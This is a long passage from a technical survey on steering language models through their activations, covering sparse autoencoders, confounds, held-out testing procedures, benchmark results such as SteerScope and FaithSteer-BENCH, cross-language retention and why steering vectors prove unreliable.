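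The same problem can affect any model. Suppose responses vary in (length, formality), and longer ones are also more formal, so that all the samples lie on the line from (−3, −1) to (3, 1). The first component is then (0.95, 0.32), which is mostly length. The judge may still call it "formality", because it is instructed to give a single word about style. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they did not control for length, variety of vocabulary or formatting such as bullet points. With written pairs, a researcher can look for a confound by inspecting the two sets of texts, but here the confound comes from how the model tends to respond, and a plausible label can hide it.

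### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Sparse autoencoders take their directions from a large body of ordinary text instead of a single prompt. One common version turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, z, and then rebuilds h from it:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b to minimize the squared distance between h and ĥ. Each entry of z is a feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is its direction. The networks in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* have 16 features per coordinate of h, use K = 32, and were trained on a billion tokens of web text.

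Limiting the number of active features is meant to make each one stand for something recognisable, but it can also favour features that combine concepts. For example, an activation of (2, 2) in coordinates (truth, style) needs two active entries if truth and style have separate features. A combined feature along (0.71, 0.71) needs only one, with a value of 2.83. If truth and formality nearly always occur together in the corpus, the combined feature saves an entry almost every time. A broad corpus makes such a feature less likely because it also contains formal falsehoods and informal truths.

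### Choosing a feature for steering

Training produces tens of thousands of unnamed features. To choose among them, a researcher can search descriptions that a language model wrote from texts that activate each feature, or use labelled texts and pick the features whose activations differ most between labels. Features chosen either way did not steer well in AxBench.

*Sparse-to-Sparse* takes the second approach but keeps all the features, weighting each by its difference of means. The autoencoder needed no labels, but building the steering vector took 67,349 labelled sentences for sentiment and 491 questions with correct and incorrect answers for truthfulness.

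Labels also reintroduce possible confounds. The new method raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions by 45.8 percentage points. A model with 355 million parameters is unlikely to have stored the facts needed for a gain that large. The selected features probably respond partly to the wording of the benchmark's correct answers, which would raise accuracy on the held-out questions too.

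Adding a feature's direction to the model may have unwanted effects, even when the feature is well chosen. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use a linear function, ŷ = xM + b, to predict how a steering vector x will change each feature. They take the column of M for the target feature, rescale it to length one and subtract a rescaled vector for the general effects that b represents. On all nine targets, this scored higher than solving for x directly, with an average of 0.36 against 0.12. The method can reduce side effects on features that the autoencoder has learned, but someone still has to choose the target feature.

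### Filtering noise out of a concept vector

Sparse features can also remove noise from a vector computed from labelled data. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) run positive and negative texts through an autoencoder and keep only the k features whose average activations differ most between the two sets. They rebuild the activations from these features, add back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, then compute a difference of means or train a linear probe as usual.

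The filter can remove features that differ slightly between the sets by chance. Like AUSteer's scoring rule, it keeps confounds, because they differ consistently. Anything the autoencoder fails to represent also remains, because the method adds the reconstruction error back.

Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, on 50 prompts each. They define success rate as how many percentage points steering added to the share of responses with the wanted behaviour. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the six behaviours.

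| Vector from | No filter | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Linear probe | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 12.3 |

The team reports an improvement for most behaviours, up to 10 points for sycophancy, when it uses the best of four values of k for each behaviour. But with one value for all six behaviours, filtering made the probes worse every time. The best average gain for the difference of means, 3.7 points, is 11 more successes in 300 prompts, which could easily be chance.

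In a further experiment, amplifying the discarded features generally lowered success rates. The table is a better guide to how much harm these features do when they are not amplified.

### What reconstruction costs

An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so a model that runs on the rebuilt version loses some ability even without steering. *Sparse-to-Sparse* measured this loss by inserting its sparse networks at every layer with no steering (α = 0). Perplexity rose and accuracy fell on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The paper's method, which trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's, reduced performance less than two alternatives did.

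The paper measures each steering gain from the same sparse model at α = 0, so its results don't include this loss. Measured this way, the new method came first in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. A user who starts with an ordinary model would have to count the loss as a side effect.

Much of the damage is avoidable. If v is a vector of changes to the features, decoding the steered features gives

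W_dec(z + αv) + b_dec = ĥ + αW_dec v

The second term is an ordinary steering vector multiplied by α. Adding it to the original activation h instead of the reconstructed ĥ applies the same shift without the reconstruction error. The shift can still harm fluency or accuracy, as with any steering vector.

### The labels needed after discovery

A person or a judge model names a direction after reading the outputs it produces, and a few outputs are rarely enough to identify what it represents. Based on the bomb-making prompt alone, the *Minecraft* vector could have represented weapons in games or fiction in general. Questions about cats and diamonds narrowed the possibilities. Naming a direction therefore requires prompts that would produce different responses depending on which name is right.

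Determining the sign takes less information. If a single labelled comparison identifies the right end of an axis 80% of the time, a majority vote over five independent comparisons does so 94% of the time. But even when the positive end is known, the negative end may not produce the opposite behaviour, so each sign needs its own test, as Mack and Turner's two anti-refusal vectors show.

Checking the effect takes the most labels, because the search produces so many candidates. Suppose a researcher tries 32 useless vectors on 20 yes-or-no questions, and each vector has an even chance of success on each question. There is a 49% chance that at least one vector succeeds on 15 or more. That vector would still have only an even chance on each new question, so its effect has to be measured on different examples from the ones used to choose it.

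Even a correctly named direction may not be the best one for steering. In preliminary tests by Mallavarapu and Gu, contrastive vectors steered more strongly than principal components. They suggest using the discovered axes to decide which contrastive data to collect, and Mack and Turner also propose finding axes before collecting contrastive data. Someone who can't write pairs could instead sort the steered responses into two groups by hand and take the difference of their means. If the original axis mixes length with formality, the person sorting has to separate them, or the new vector will mix them too.

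## Testing an intervention on unseen prompts, concepts and languages

A researcher who tries enough vectors, layers and strengths will find some that do well on the examples used to choose them. Researchers can therefore tell whether an intervention works only by testing it on text they didn't use to build or choose it. The strength of this evidence depends on how the new text differs from the old. For example, a vector that works on new English questions may fail on the same questions in Korean.

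### A test procedure

1. Split the data into three parts. Build the intervention from the first, choose its layer, token positions and strength on the second, and take the reported results only from the third.
2. Fix those choices before the test, and keep them for every further test, including those in other languages or formats.
3. Run the test prompts through three controls: the unsteered model, the model with a written prompt that asks for the behaviour, and the model with a shuffled-label vector.
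4. Measure side effects at the same strength as the target effect, and report the two together.
5. If the training data may contain a confound, add test texts in which it no longer goes with the target.

The first two steps matter most when the tuning set is small. Suppose a researcher tries 14 strengths on five prompts each, and all 14 are actually equally good. Jin and colleagues found that AxBench scores for a single concept vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so an average over five prompts has a standard error of 0.19. If the 14 averages vary independently, the highest will exceed the true score by about 0.33, which is more than the entire score of the difference-of-means method in AxBench. Scoring the chosen strength on five fresh prompts, as Wu and colleagues do, removes this overestimate.

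Each control rules out a different explanation. Running the unsteered model tests whether the behaviour was already present, a written prompt tests whether there is an easier way to produce it, and a shuffled-label vector tests whether almost any vector of the same length would have the same effect. To make a shuffled-label vector, the researcher assigns the training labels at random and repeats the whole procedure. The means of two random halves are nearly equal, so their difference is small and the researcher has to rescale it to the length of the real vector.

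Comparison with a shuffled-label vector can't reveal a confound, because shuffling breaks the label's link to style as thoroughly as its link to truth. A vector that represents only style will therefore easily outperform the shuffled-label vector. The fifth step addresses this problem. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes a test in which some feature of the training texts' setting strongly predicts the label. At test time, that link is weaker, absent or reversed, while the share of each label stays the same.

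In the toy model's training set, the true statements were formal and the false ones informal. The reversed test set contains informal truths, (1, −1, 5), and formal falsehoods, (−1, 1, 5). Classifying these statements along the truth direction labels them all correctly, while classifying them along the style direction labels them all incorrectly. The confounded vector (2, 2, 0) gives both kinds the same score.

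### Four different claims

"It generalises" can mean at least four things.

| What is new in the test | What stays the same | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Behaviour, language and format | The effect isn't tied to the training prompts |
| Concepts | Language, format and the way the training responses were written | A network can turn an unfamiliar description into a suitable edit |
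| Languages | Behaviour and meaning | The effect doesn't depend on English text |
| Formats | The question and its correct answer | The effect doesn't depend on how the text is written out |

The second claim applies only to methods that steer from a description, since a vector built for one concept doesn't help with another. The later rows usually test the model on text further from its training text, but success in one row doesn't guarantee success in the rows above it. FLAS, the network that moves activations in several small steps, does well on new concepts in English but much less well on familiar concepts in other languages.

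Test tasks can also differ from the fitting task by varying degrees. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) fits its intervention on TruthfulQA, then tests it on two other sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and on MMLU and GSM8K. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test whether the gain in truthfulness carries over, while MMLU and GSM8K mainly test whether the intervention harms abilities it was not meant to change.

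### SteerScope: 23 methods under one procedure

SteerScope, the test suite that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, covers 23 methods in four families:

- methods that compute an edit without training, such as the difference of means
- methods that optimise an edit for each concept, such as ReFT-r1
- networks that steer from a description, namely HyperSteer and FLAS
- baselines that don't edit activations directly: two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full finetuning.

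The team ran the methods on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, applying every single-layer method at layer 20. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of responses for each of 500 concepts. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, but only one contains the concept. Because the pairs are matched, the results show only how the methods perform with good data.

Of the 15 metrics, one is the concept mark from AxBench and eleven are side effects. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much it depends on the amount of training data, and how much it depends on which examples the data contains. The side effects are:

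- fluency and relevance to the instruction, both marked by GPT-4o-mini
- accuracy on MMLU, on SuperGLUE (language understanding) and on easy problems from MATH
- obedience to instructions that a program can check
- accuracy on TruthfulQA
- two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

To combine the eleven scores, the team computes how much worse each one is than the unsteered model's, divides that difference by the length of the score's scale, and averages the results. A fall in fluency from 1.8 to 1.4 on the two-point scale counts as 0.2, and a fall in MMLU accuracy from 60% to 55% counts as 0.05. The average can stay small even when there is a serious problem. If compliance with harmful requests rose by 55 percentage points and nothing else changed, the average would be only 0.05.

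### What "not beaten by steering" means

No activation method both expressed concepts more strongly than the written prompt and caused smaller composite side effects, on either model. A-PSR, which adds a learned vector at every layer and varies its strength from token to token, raised the concept mark by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. In the English part of the language test, it also raised the AxBench score more than prompting did, by 0.95 against 0.84 on the smaller model and by 1.18 against 1.03 on the larger one. A-PSR is therefore the better choice on AxBench alone, but its stronger effect comes with larger side effects when all eleven are included.

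The result depends little on weighting the side effects equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random weightings of the eleven side effects, and prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them on both models. When they drew weightings that put most of the weight on a few side effects, prompting remained unbeaten in 89% and 92% of them on the two models. A user who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

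On the 9B model, the shuffled-label control raised the English AxBench score by 0.027, and two of the 23 methods did worse than that. One was AUSteer, which edits a few individual coordinates and also scored below the control on the 2B model. AUSteer had improved accuracy on reasoning questions in Feng and colleagues' own tests, so success on tasks with an answer key is weak evidence that a method can work a concept into open-ended text.

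Very weak steering with some vectors raised the 2B model's accuracy on MMLU, which the steering did not target. The gain disappeared or became a loss when the team reversed the vector's sign. If any small disturbance helped, both signs should have raised accuracy. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that the concepts are entangled with the abilities MMLU measures.

### Steering in four other languages

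The language test uses 50 concepts, with 20 instructions for each, in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The interventions and their strengths come from English data. For each language, ΔO is the average AxBench score of the steered model minus that of the unsteered model on the same prompts. Retention is then

retention = (average ΔO in the other four languages) / (ΔO in English)

Subtracting the unsteered score corrects for baseline quality, in case the model writes worse Korean than English even without steering. Yang and colleagues omit the ratio when ΔO in English is below 0.1, because dividing by a very small number gives erratic results. The table shows some of their results for the 2B model. Gains and losses are in points on the judge's 0-to-2 scale, and each cell gives the English figure first, then the average for the other languages.

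| Method | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.92 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.32 → 0.56 | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.66 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 0.46 |
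| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 0.43 |

The difference of means and FLAS have similar retention but fail in different ways. The difference of means adds as much of the concept in other languages as in English, but the damage to relevance and fluency more than doubles. Its ΔO falls from 0.219 to 0.101, a retention of 0.46. FLAS loses more than half of its concept gain outside English, while its relevance loss shrinks slightly. Lowering the strength might reduce the damage from the difference of means but would further weaken the concept under FLAS. Like the difference of means, most methods do more damage outside English. Relevance suffered more there for 11 of the 13 methods with a valid ratio, and fluency for 9 of them.

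Retention is also a fraction of an effect, so a method can have high retention and a small gain. FLAS still raised the AxBench score by 0.262 in the other languages, more than twice as much as the difference of means did. On the 9B model, a linear probe had the highest retention, 1.23, but its gain outside English was only 0.26. FLAS had a retention of 0.70 and a gain of 0.60.

The test may favour prompting in two ways. First, the prompt's instruction about the concept stayed in English when the question changed language, and the judge's instructions don't mention the language of the answer, so a model could answer a Korean question in English without losing marks. With a blunter fixed prompt, the 9B model's fluency mark outside English rose by 0.12, as one would expect if some replies had switched to English. Second, prompting has no strength to tune, whereas the steering methods used the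 strength that worked best in English and might have done better with another. This second difference is realistic, since few users will retune a vector for each language.

The team chose these strengths on the English evaluation set without holding out any prompts. This probably inflates the scores only slightly. With one strength per method and 500 concepts, an average AxBench score has a standard error of about 0.01, so choosing the best of 14 strengths would raise it by about 0.02 at most.

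### Why FLAS does well on new concepts but not in new languages

On this same 2B model, FLAS had scored 1.015 on held-out concepts in English, well above prompting. The two results are compatible because the tests change different inputs. The network computes each move from the activation h and the description c. A held-out concept changes c, often to a phrase that closely resembles one from training, while the English prompts still give familiar values of h. A Chinese prompt changes h instead. The network has already learned the description, but it was not trained on activations from Chinese text, so it has not learned which way to move them. The difference of means adds the same vector whatever h is, which may be why its concept gain doesn't change.

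This explanation is plausible but untested, and dependence on h can't be the full explanation, because HyperSteer also uses the prompt's activations and its concept gain held up. One possible reason for the difference is that HyperSteer computes a single vector for the whole response, while FLAS recalculates its steering three times for every token.

The setup may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues trained FLAS on 500 concepts, whereas Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000. The strength search selected a flow time of 2.5 for the 2B model, outside the range of 0.5 to 2 used in training. For the 9B model it selected 2, and there the concept gain fell only from 1.15 to 1.01. Layer 20 is also about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one. Running the 2B model in Chinese with a flow time of 2 would separate the effect of flow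 time from the other possible causes.

### How much data each method needs

SteerScope's sample-efficiency test repeats the training with 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples per concept and compares each result with the full 144:

efficiency(n) = 100 × ΔO with n examples / ΔO with 144 examples

On the 9B model, HyperSteer and the difference of means kept a relatively large share of their effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. HyperSteer has an advantage because it trains one network on all the concepts together, so the network still sees many examples in total when there are only a few per concept. The test uses the same steering strength that suited the full data, which may be wrong for a vector built from six examples.

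A separate test measures how sensitive each method is to the choice of training examples. The team drew five sets of 24 examples per concept and trained each method on each set. The average gains are compared with the full-data gains from the English part of the language test below. The two tests used different prompts and sampling settings, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | 2B, 24 examples | 2B, 144 examples | 9B, 24 examples | 9B, 144 examples |
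|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| FLAS | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The difference of means looks efficient on the larger model but keeps only about an eighth of its gain on the smaller one. For a typical concept on the smaller model, the standard deviation of its results across sets of examples was 0.039, larger than the average gain of 0.027. Someone with two dozen examples and a small model could easily conclude that a concept can or can't be steered, depending on which examples they collected.

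### FaithSteer-BENCH: one strength, many disturbances

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, follow the first two steps of the procedure more strictly. They choose each method's strength on calibration data that doesn't overlap with any test, then keep it fixed for all the tests. The benchmark covers eight behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, all as multiple-choice questions. They test Contrastive Activation Addition, two versions of principal components, and ITI, which steers with a linear probe. They use Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

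The stress tests keep the question and the target answer but change what surrounds them:

- a rule that the model must always side with humans
- a message that casts the exchange as an evaluation by a governance body
- answer options labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B
- a Chinese translation
- the question in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

Another test rebuilds the vector from 5%, 10% or 15% of the training pairs to measure how much the results depend on the data rather than on the prompt. The table shows the average probability of the target answer for Contrastive Activation Addition. Every column after the first is for the steered model.

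| Behaviour and model | Unsteered | Steered | Evaluation message | Options 1 and 2 | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination, Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Refusal, Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Refusal, Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Refusal, Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

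Changing the answer labels is a useful check because the method builds its vectors from answer letters. The effect mostly survived the change, so the vectors can't represent only a preference for A or B.

The Base64 results are harder to interpret. Across two methods, two behaviours and four models, all 16 figures lie between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would give. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that steering is brittle, but models of this size may have been unable to read the encoded questions. The unsteered model's results on the same questions would help to settle this, but the benchmark's robustness measure doesn't use them. It divides the steered model's probability under stress by its probability on ordinary prompts. Because the measure leaves out the unsteered model, the rise from 0.75 to 0.86 under the evaluation message could also come from the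 message alone.

The benchmark applies three pass-or-fail gates to its results. To pass the first, steering must raise the target probability by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70, raise accuracy by at least 5 points, and have a consistent effect across inputs. The second allows general accuracy to fall by at most 2 points. The third requires the model to keep at least 80% of the target probability under the worst stress test. Ding and colleagues report gate results for refusal, using two methods on four models. All eight combinations failed the first gate. On all four models, Contrastive Activation Addition passed the second gate and ITI failed it.

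Only Contrastive Activation Addition on Gemma 7B passed the third, and that pass means little. Its target probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is 83% of the original. On Llama 2 7B Chat it fell from 0.77 to 0.51, or 66%. Both models ended at about the level of guessing, and Gemma passed because it started closer to that level. SteerScope's formula avoids this by subtracting the unsteered model's score in each condition before taking the ratio.

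### The same numbers, written as words

An October 2026 experiment changed only the format. It comes from *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether a student model can acquire an ability from a teacher model's writing on unrelated subjects. The task was to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, given four whole numbers between −50 and 50 as input. No model could have been trained on this function before. For comparison, the team optimised a steering vector directly on 48,000 examples of the task and added it at the last token of the prompt. They chose its layer and training settings using 2,000 further examples and tested it on 3,000 more.

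The table gives R², the share of variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explain. Always predicting the average output scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. The last column gives R² for a simple linear formula fitted to the same task.

| Test inputs | Steering vector | Student | Teacher | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New whole numbers | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
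| The same numbers plus one half | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| The same whole numbers, as English words | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

On new whole numbers written as digits, the vector did as well as the student. When the numbers were written as words ("twenty-five" instead of "25"), the correct answers didn't change, but using the vector was worse than not using it. The teacher also lost almost half its score, so the new format was harder for every model, but the teacher and student each kept a good part of what they had learned. The vector and the student would have looked equally good if the only test had been new prompts in the original format.

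A second task, counting letters in a list of words, gave a similar result. The vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8% when the answer was between 0 and 10, the range in its training data. On 1,500 examples with answers from 11 to 15, the steered model got none right, while the best student got 11.1% right. For this task, the team chose the vector's settings on the same examples that produced the 48.8%, so that figure is slightly inflated.

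The results show that a good score on thousands of new examples can depend on a detail that all of those examples share. But both tasks require the vector to supply a skill, which is more than most users want from steering, so the results don't show that a vector for politeness would fail when a number is written in words.

### Why scores from different papers don't match

Two papers can report widely different AxBench scores for the same method, model and layer. The table compares earlier scores at layer 20 with the English gains in SteerScope. For FLAS and HyperSteer, both the earlier scores and the SteerScope gains are for concepts in the methods' training data.

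| Method | 2B, earlier score | 2B, SteerScope | 9B, earlier score | 9B, SteerScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| FLAS | 1.03 | 0.62 | 1.19 | 0.85 |
| HyperSteer | 0.74 | 0.58 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Vector trained on the language-modelling loss | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

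SteerScope's figures are gains over the unsteered model, so they are somewhat lower than plain scores, but this can't explain why the methods' order changes. On the 2B model, FLAS beats prompting by 0.29 in the earlier figures and loses to it by 0.23 in SteerScope.

The evaluations differ in several ways at once. GPT-4o-mini generated the earlier training responses and steering prompts, while DeepSeek-V3.2 generated those for SteerScope. Yang and colleagues pick one steering strength for each method, whereas AxBench picks one for each concept. The earlier FLAS scores come from a fixed setting and longer responses. Jørgensen and Hansen use 20 instructions instead of ten and choose among 20 strengths for each pairing of a feature with a label. A difference between two methods' scores is therefore informative only when one team has run both methods under the same conditions.

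Even then, the result depends on the judge. In AxBench's check of GPT-4o-mini, five people each rated 30 steered responses. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge is thus about as good as one more human rater, but raters often disagree on this task. Random disagreement averages out over thousands of responses, but a consistent preference, such as for a certain writing style, doesn't. The raters also scored responses from only one model and layer, so the check gives little support for using the same judge in Korean.

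*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use model judges, found that beyond a modest number of test items, adding judges improves reliability much more than adding items, which barely helps. It recommends naming the judges and reporting the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap that a test of that size can reliably find. For AxBench, the spread between concepts that Jin and colleagues measured implies that if each method is tested on its own random set of 100 concepts, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of roughly 0.1. With 500 concepts each, the detectable gap falls to roughly 0.04, and testing both methods on the same concepts can lower it further. These estimates don't account for the judge's own preferences.

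The evidence also covers a limited range of models. SteerScope's larger model has 9 billion parameters and FaithSteer-BENCH's largest has 13 billion, and both benchmarks use models from 2025 or earlier. Size clearly affects results within that range, as prompting's AxBench score rises from 0.73 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.08 on the larger, and FLAS's retention across languages rises from 0.43 to 0.70. Neither trend can safely be extended to a model many times larger, so anyone who steers one will have to rerun the controls on it.

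## Finding out why an intervention fails

A weak result could come from mislabelled examples, a behaviour that has no single direction in the model, or an unsuitable set of test questions. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the result alone doesn't show which one to use. Most of the tests that distinguish these causes reuse data the researcher already has.

### The target score rises while other answers turn wrong

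A vector built to improve a model's judgement may only make one answer more likely. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe an extreme case. They asked models whether a premise entails or contradicts a hypothesis. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, even when the premise was that Alice is married to Bob and the hypothesis was that Alice is married to Alice. It therefore got 99.7% of 11,427 entailments right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

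To correct this, Yuan and Vlachos took the average activation on 100 contradictions that the model got right with the help of worked examples, and subtracted the average on 100 that it got wrong. Both groups consist of contradictions, so the subtraction removes the effect of question type. But every success ended in the word "contradiction" and every failure in the word "entailment", so the vector mixes the difference between right and wrong answers with the difference between the two words. Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound.

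At first the vector seemed to work perfectly. Applied at layer 13 of 16, and only to questions whose answer was "contradiction", it raised accuracy on them to 100%. It did no harm elsewhere because the researchers didn't apply it elsewhere. Their test for the confound, cross-rule transfer, removes that protection:

1. Find related tasks that use the same answer labels and on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
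2. Steer every question in these tasks, at the strength that fixed the original problem.
3. Measure the accuracy and count which labels the wrong answers use.
4. If accuracy collapses and nearly all the errors are the label that steering was meant to encourage, the vector is a label bias.

Steering reduced accuracy on 500 entailment questions from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times, compared with twice before. A vector from principal components reduced accuracy to 44.2%, so the problem doesn't depend on taking a difference of means. A vector built from failures on MNLI, a collection of more natural sentences, reduced accuracy to 35.4% on MNLI questions that the model had handled well.

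In a further experiment, steering only the final label token restored all the contradictions, while steering only the reasoning before it restored none. The vector therefore changed the answer without changing the reasoning.

Another control added a constant to the label's score instead of steering. It matched the vector's accuracy on three other reasoning tasks, but this is weaker evidence because any two interventions that force the same label will have the same accuracy. On one of these tasks, CLUTRR, a balanced test of family relations, accuracy was 50% both before and after steering. The model had switched from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction", a change visible only in the label counts.

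The shuffled-label control recommended in the previous section can mislead here. Yuan and Vlachos found that a vector from shuffled labels also "repaired" every contradiction. If a set of activations varies mainly by the label the model is about to write, the small difference between two random halves tends to lie along the label axis. Rescaling that difference produces a strong label vector with a random sign. A shuffled vector that works therefore suggests a problem with the training data.

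It is unclear whether weaker steering would pass the test. Yuan and Vlachos state that no strength restores contradictions without ruining entailments, but their printed results show 100% accuracy on both the source data and CLUTRR at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Accuracy collapses only at 1.5, the strength they used. If those figures are right, the model could already tell the two kinds of question apart, and weak steering was enough to move its threshold. Running cross-rule transfer at a strength of 0.5 would settle this.

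### Whether the proposed remedies would work

Yuan and Vlachos propose three remedies but test none of them. One is to balance successes and failures across both labels so that the label cancels, as style does when half the pairs have formal truths and the other half informal ones. Such cases are hard to find because the model failed on only about 30 of the 11,427 entailments and, without worked examples, never succeeded on a contradiction. The method also assumes that the model represents whether its answers are correct. If it doesn't, nothing useful remains after the label cancels.

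The second remedy deletes the part of the vector that directly raises one label word's score over the other's. This takes little computation, but the three layers after layer 13 could still turn some other direction into the same label. The third remedy swaps the labels in half the training examples so that neither word always stands for a contradiction, but earlier work had found that balanced labels don't guarantee balanced steering.

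### The average improves but many inputs move the wrong way

That earlier work is Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied Contrastive Activation Addition to 40 multiple-choice datasets and measured its effect on each question separately. Their measure is the logit difference,

m = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

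where a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. They computed m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line. A negative slope means that steering pushes that question away from the target behaviour. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes even though many of the averages were positive.

The answer format was part of the cause. The team had randomised which letter stood for the target answer, so the vector shouldn't have favoured A or B. But the models were easier to steer towards the target when it was labelled with a particular letter, and that letter varied by dataset. They had the same kind of bias with "Yes" and "No". If steering raises m by 3 when the target is B and lowers it by 1 when the target is A, the average gain is 1, but half the questions move the wrong way. Comparing the gains for each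 letter and each answer word reveals the bias. In many datasets, though, such biases left much of the variation unexplained.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, more widely available from February 2026), Braun looked for the rest of the explanation in the training activations. Braun built vectors for 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs each, and tested them on 500 new questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

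Two measurements predicted which behaviours would be unreliable. One, directional agreement, is the average cosine between the steering vector and the differences for individual pairs. The other, d′, measures how well the vector separates the two groups of training activations. It is the distance between the groups' averages along the vector, divided by their typical standard deviation. If both groups follow a bell curve, about 2% of each group falls past the midpoint between the averages when d′ is 4, and about 31% does when d′ is 1. Higher values of either measurement were associated with larger average effects and fewer inputs steered the wrong way, and the rank correlations were statistically significant.

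The ratio of the individual differences' average length to the length of their mean gives nearly the same information as directional agreement. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, which shortens the mean and raises the ratio. If they all have the same length, the ratio is 1 divided by the average cosine. The ratio was around 2 for Braun's most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable.

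Cancellation produces inputs that steer the wrong way. Suppose the difference along one axis is +2 in some pairs and −2 in others.

| Pairs with +2 | Pairs with −2 | Steering vector | Length ratio | Average cosine | Inputs moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 75% | 25% | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 37.5% |

Difference vectors in real data can also disagree by being at right angles, so the last column does not predict real results. The example does show that a single direction cannot work when the behaviour requires opposite shifts on different inputs. No value of α suits all of them, and a larger α pushes some inputs further the wrong way. Braun argues that such behaviours need an edit that can depend on the activation. More data is unlikely to help, since 150 pairs already gave a stable vector for most behaviours.

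The measurements are for comparing behaviours, not ways of writing the training prompts. Braun tried seven prompt formats, and those that added an instruction or worked examples produced much higher directional agreement but didn't steer better overall. This is probably because the same instruction appears in every positive prompt and shifts every activation in the same way, even if the shift has little to do with the behaviour. High directional agreement is therefore reassuring only if the positive texts share no wording.

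Braun also found that other linear classifiers could separate the two groups even when the steering vector could not, but this doesn't show that a better direction exists. With 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, some direction will separate almost any two groups perfectly, and Braun measured the separation on the same activations used to train the classifiers. The evidence is also limited to one 2023 model and multiple-choice questions, and the correlations do not establish a cause.

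### The vector is weak, or a second behaviour comes with it

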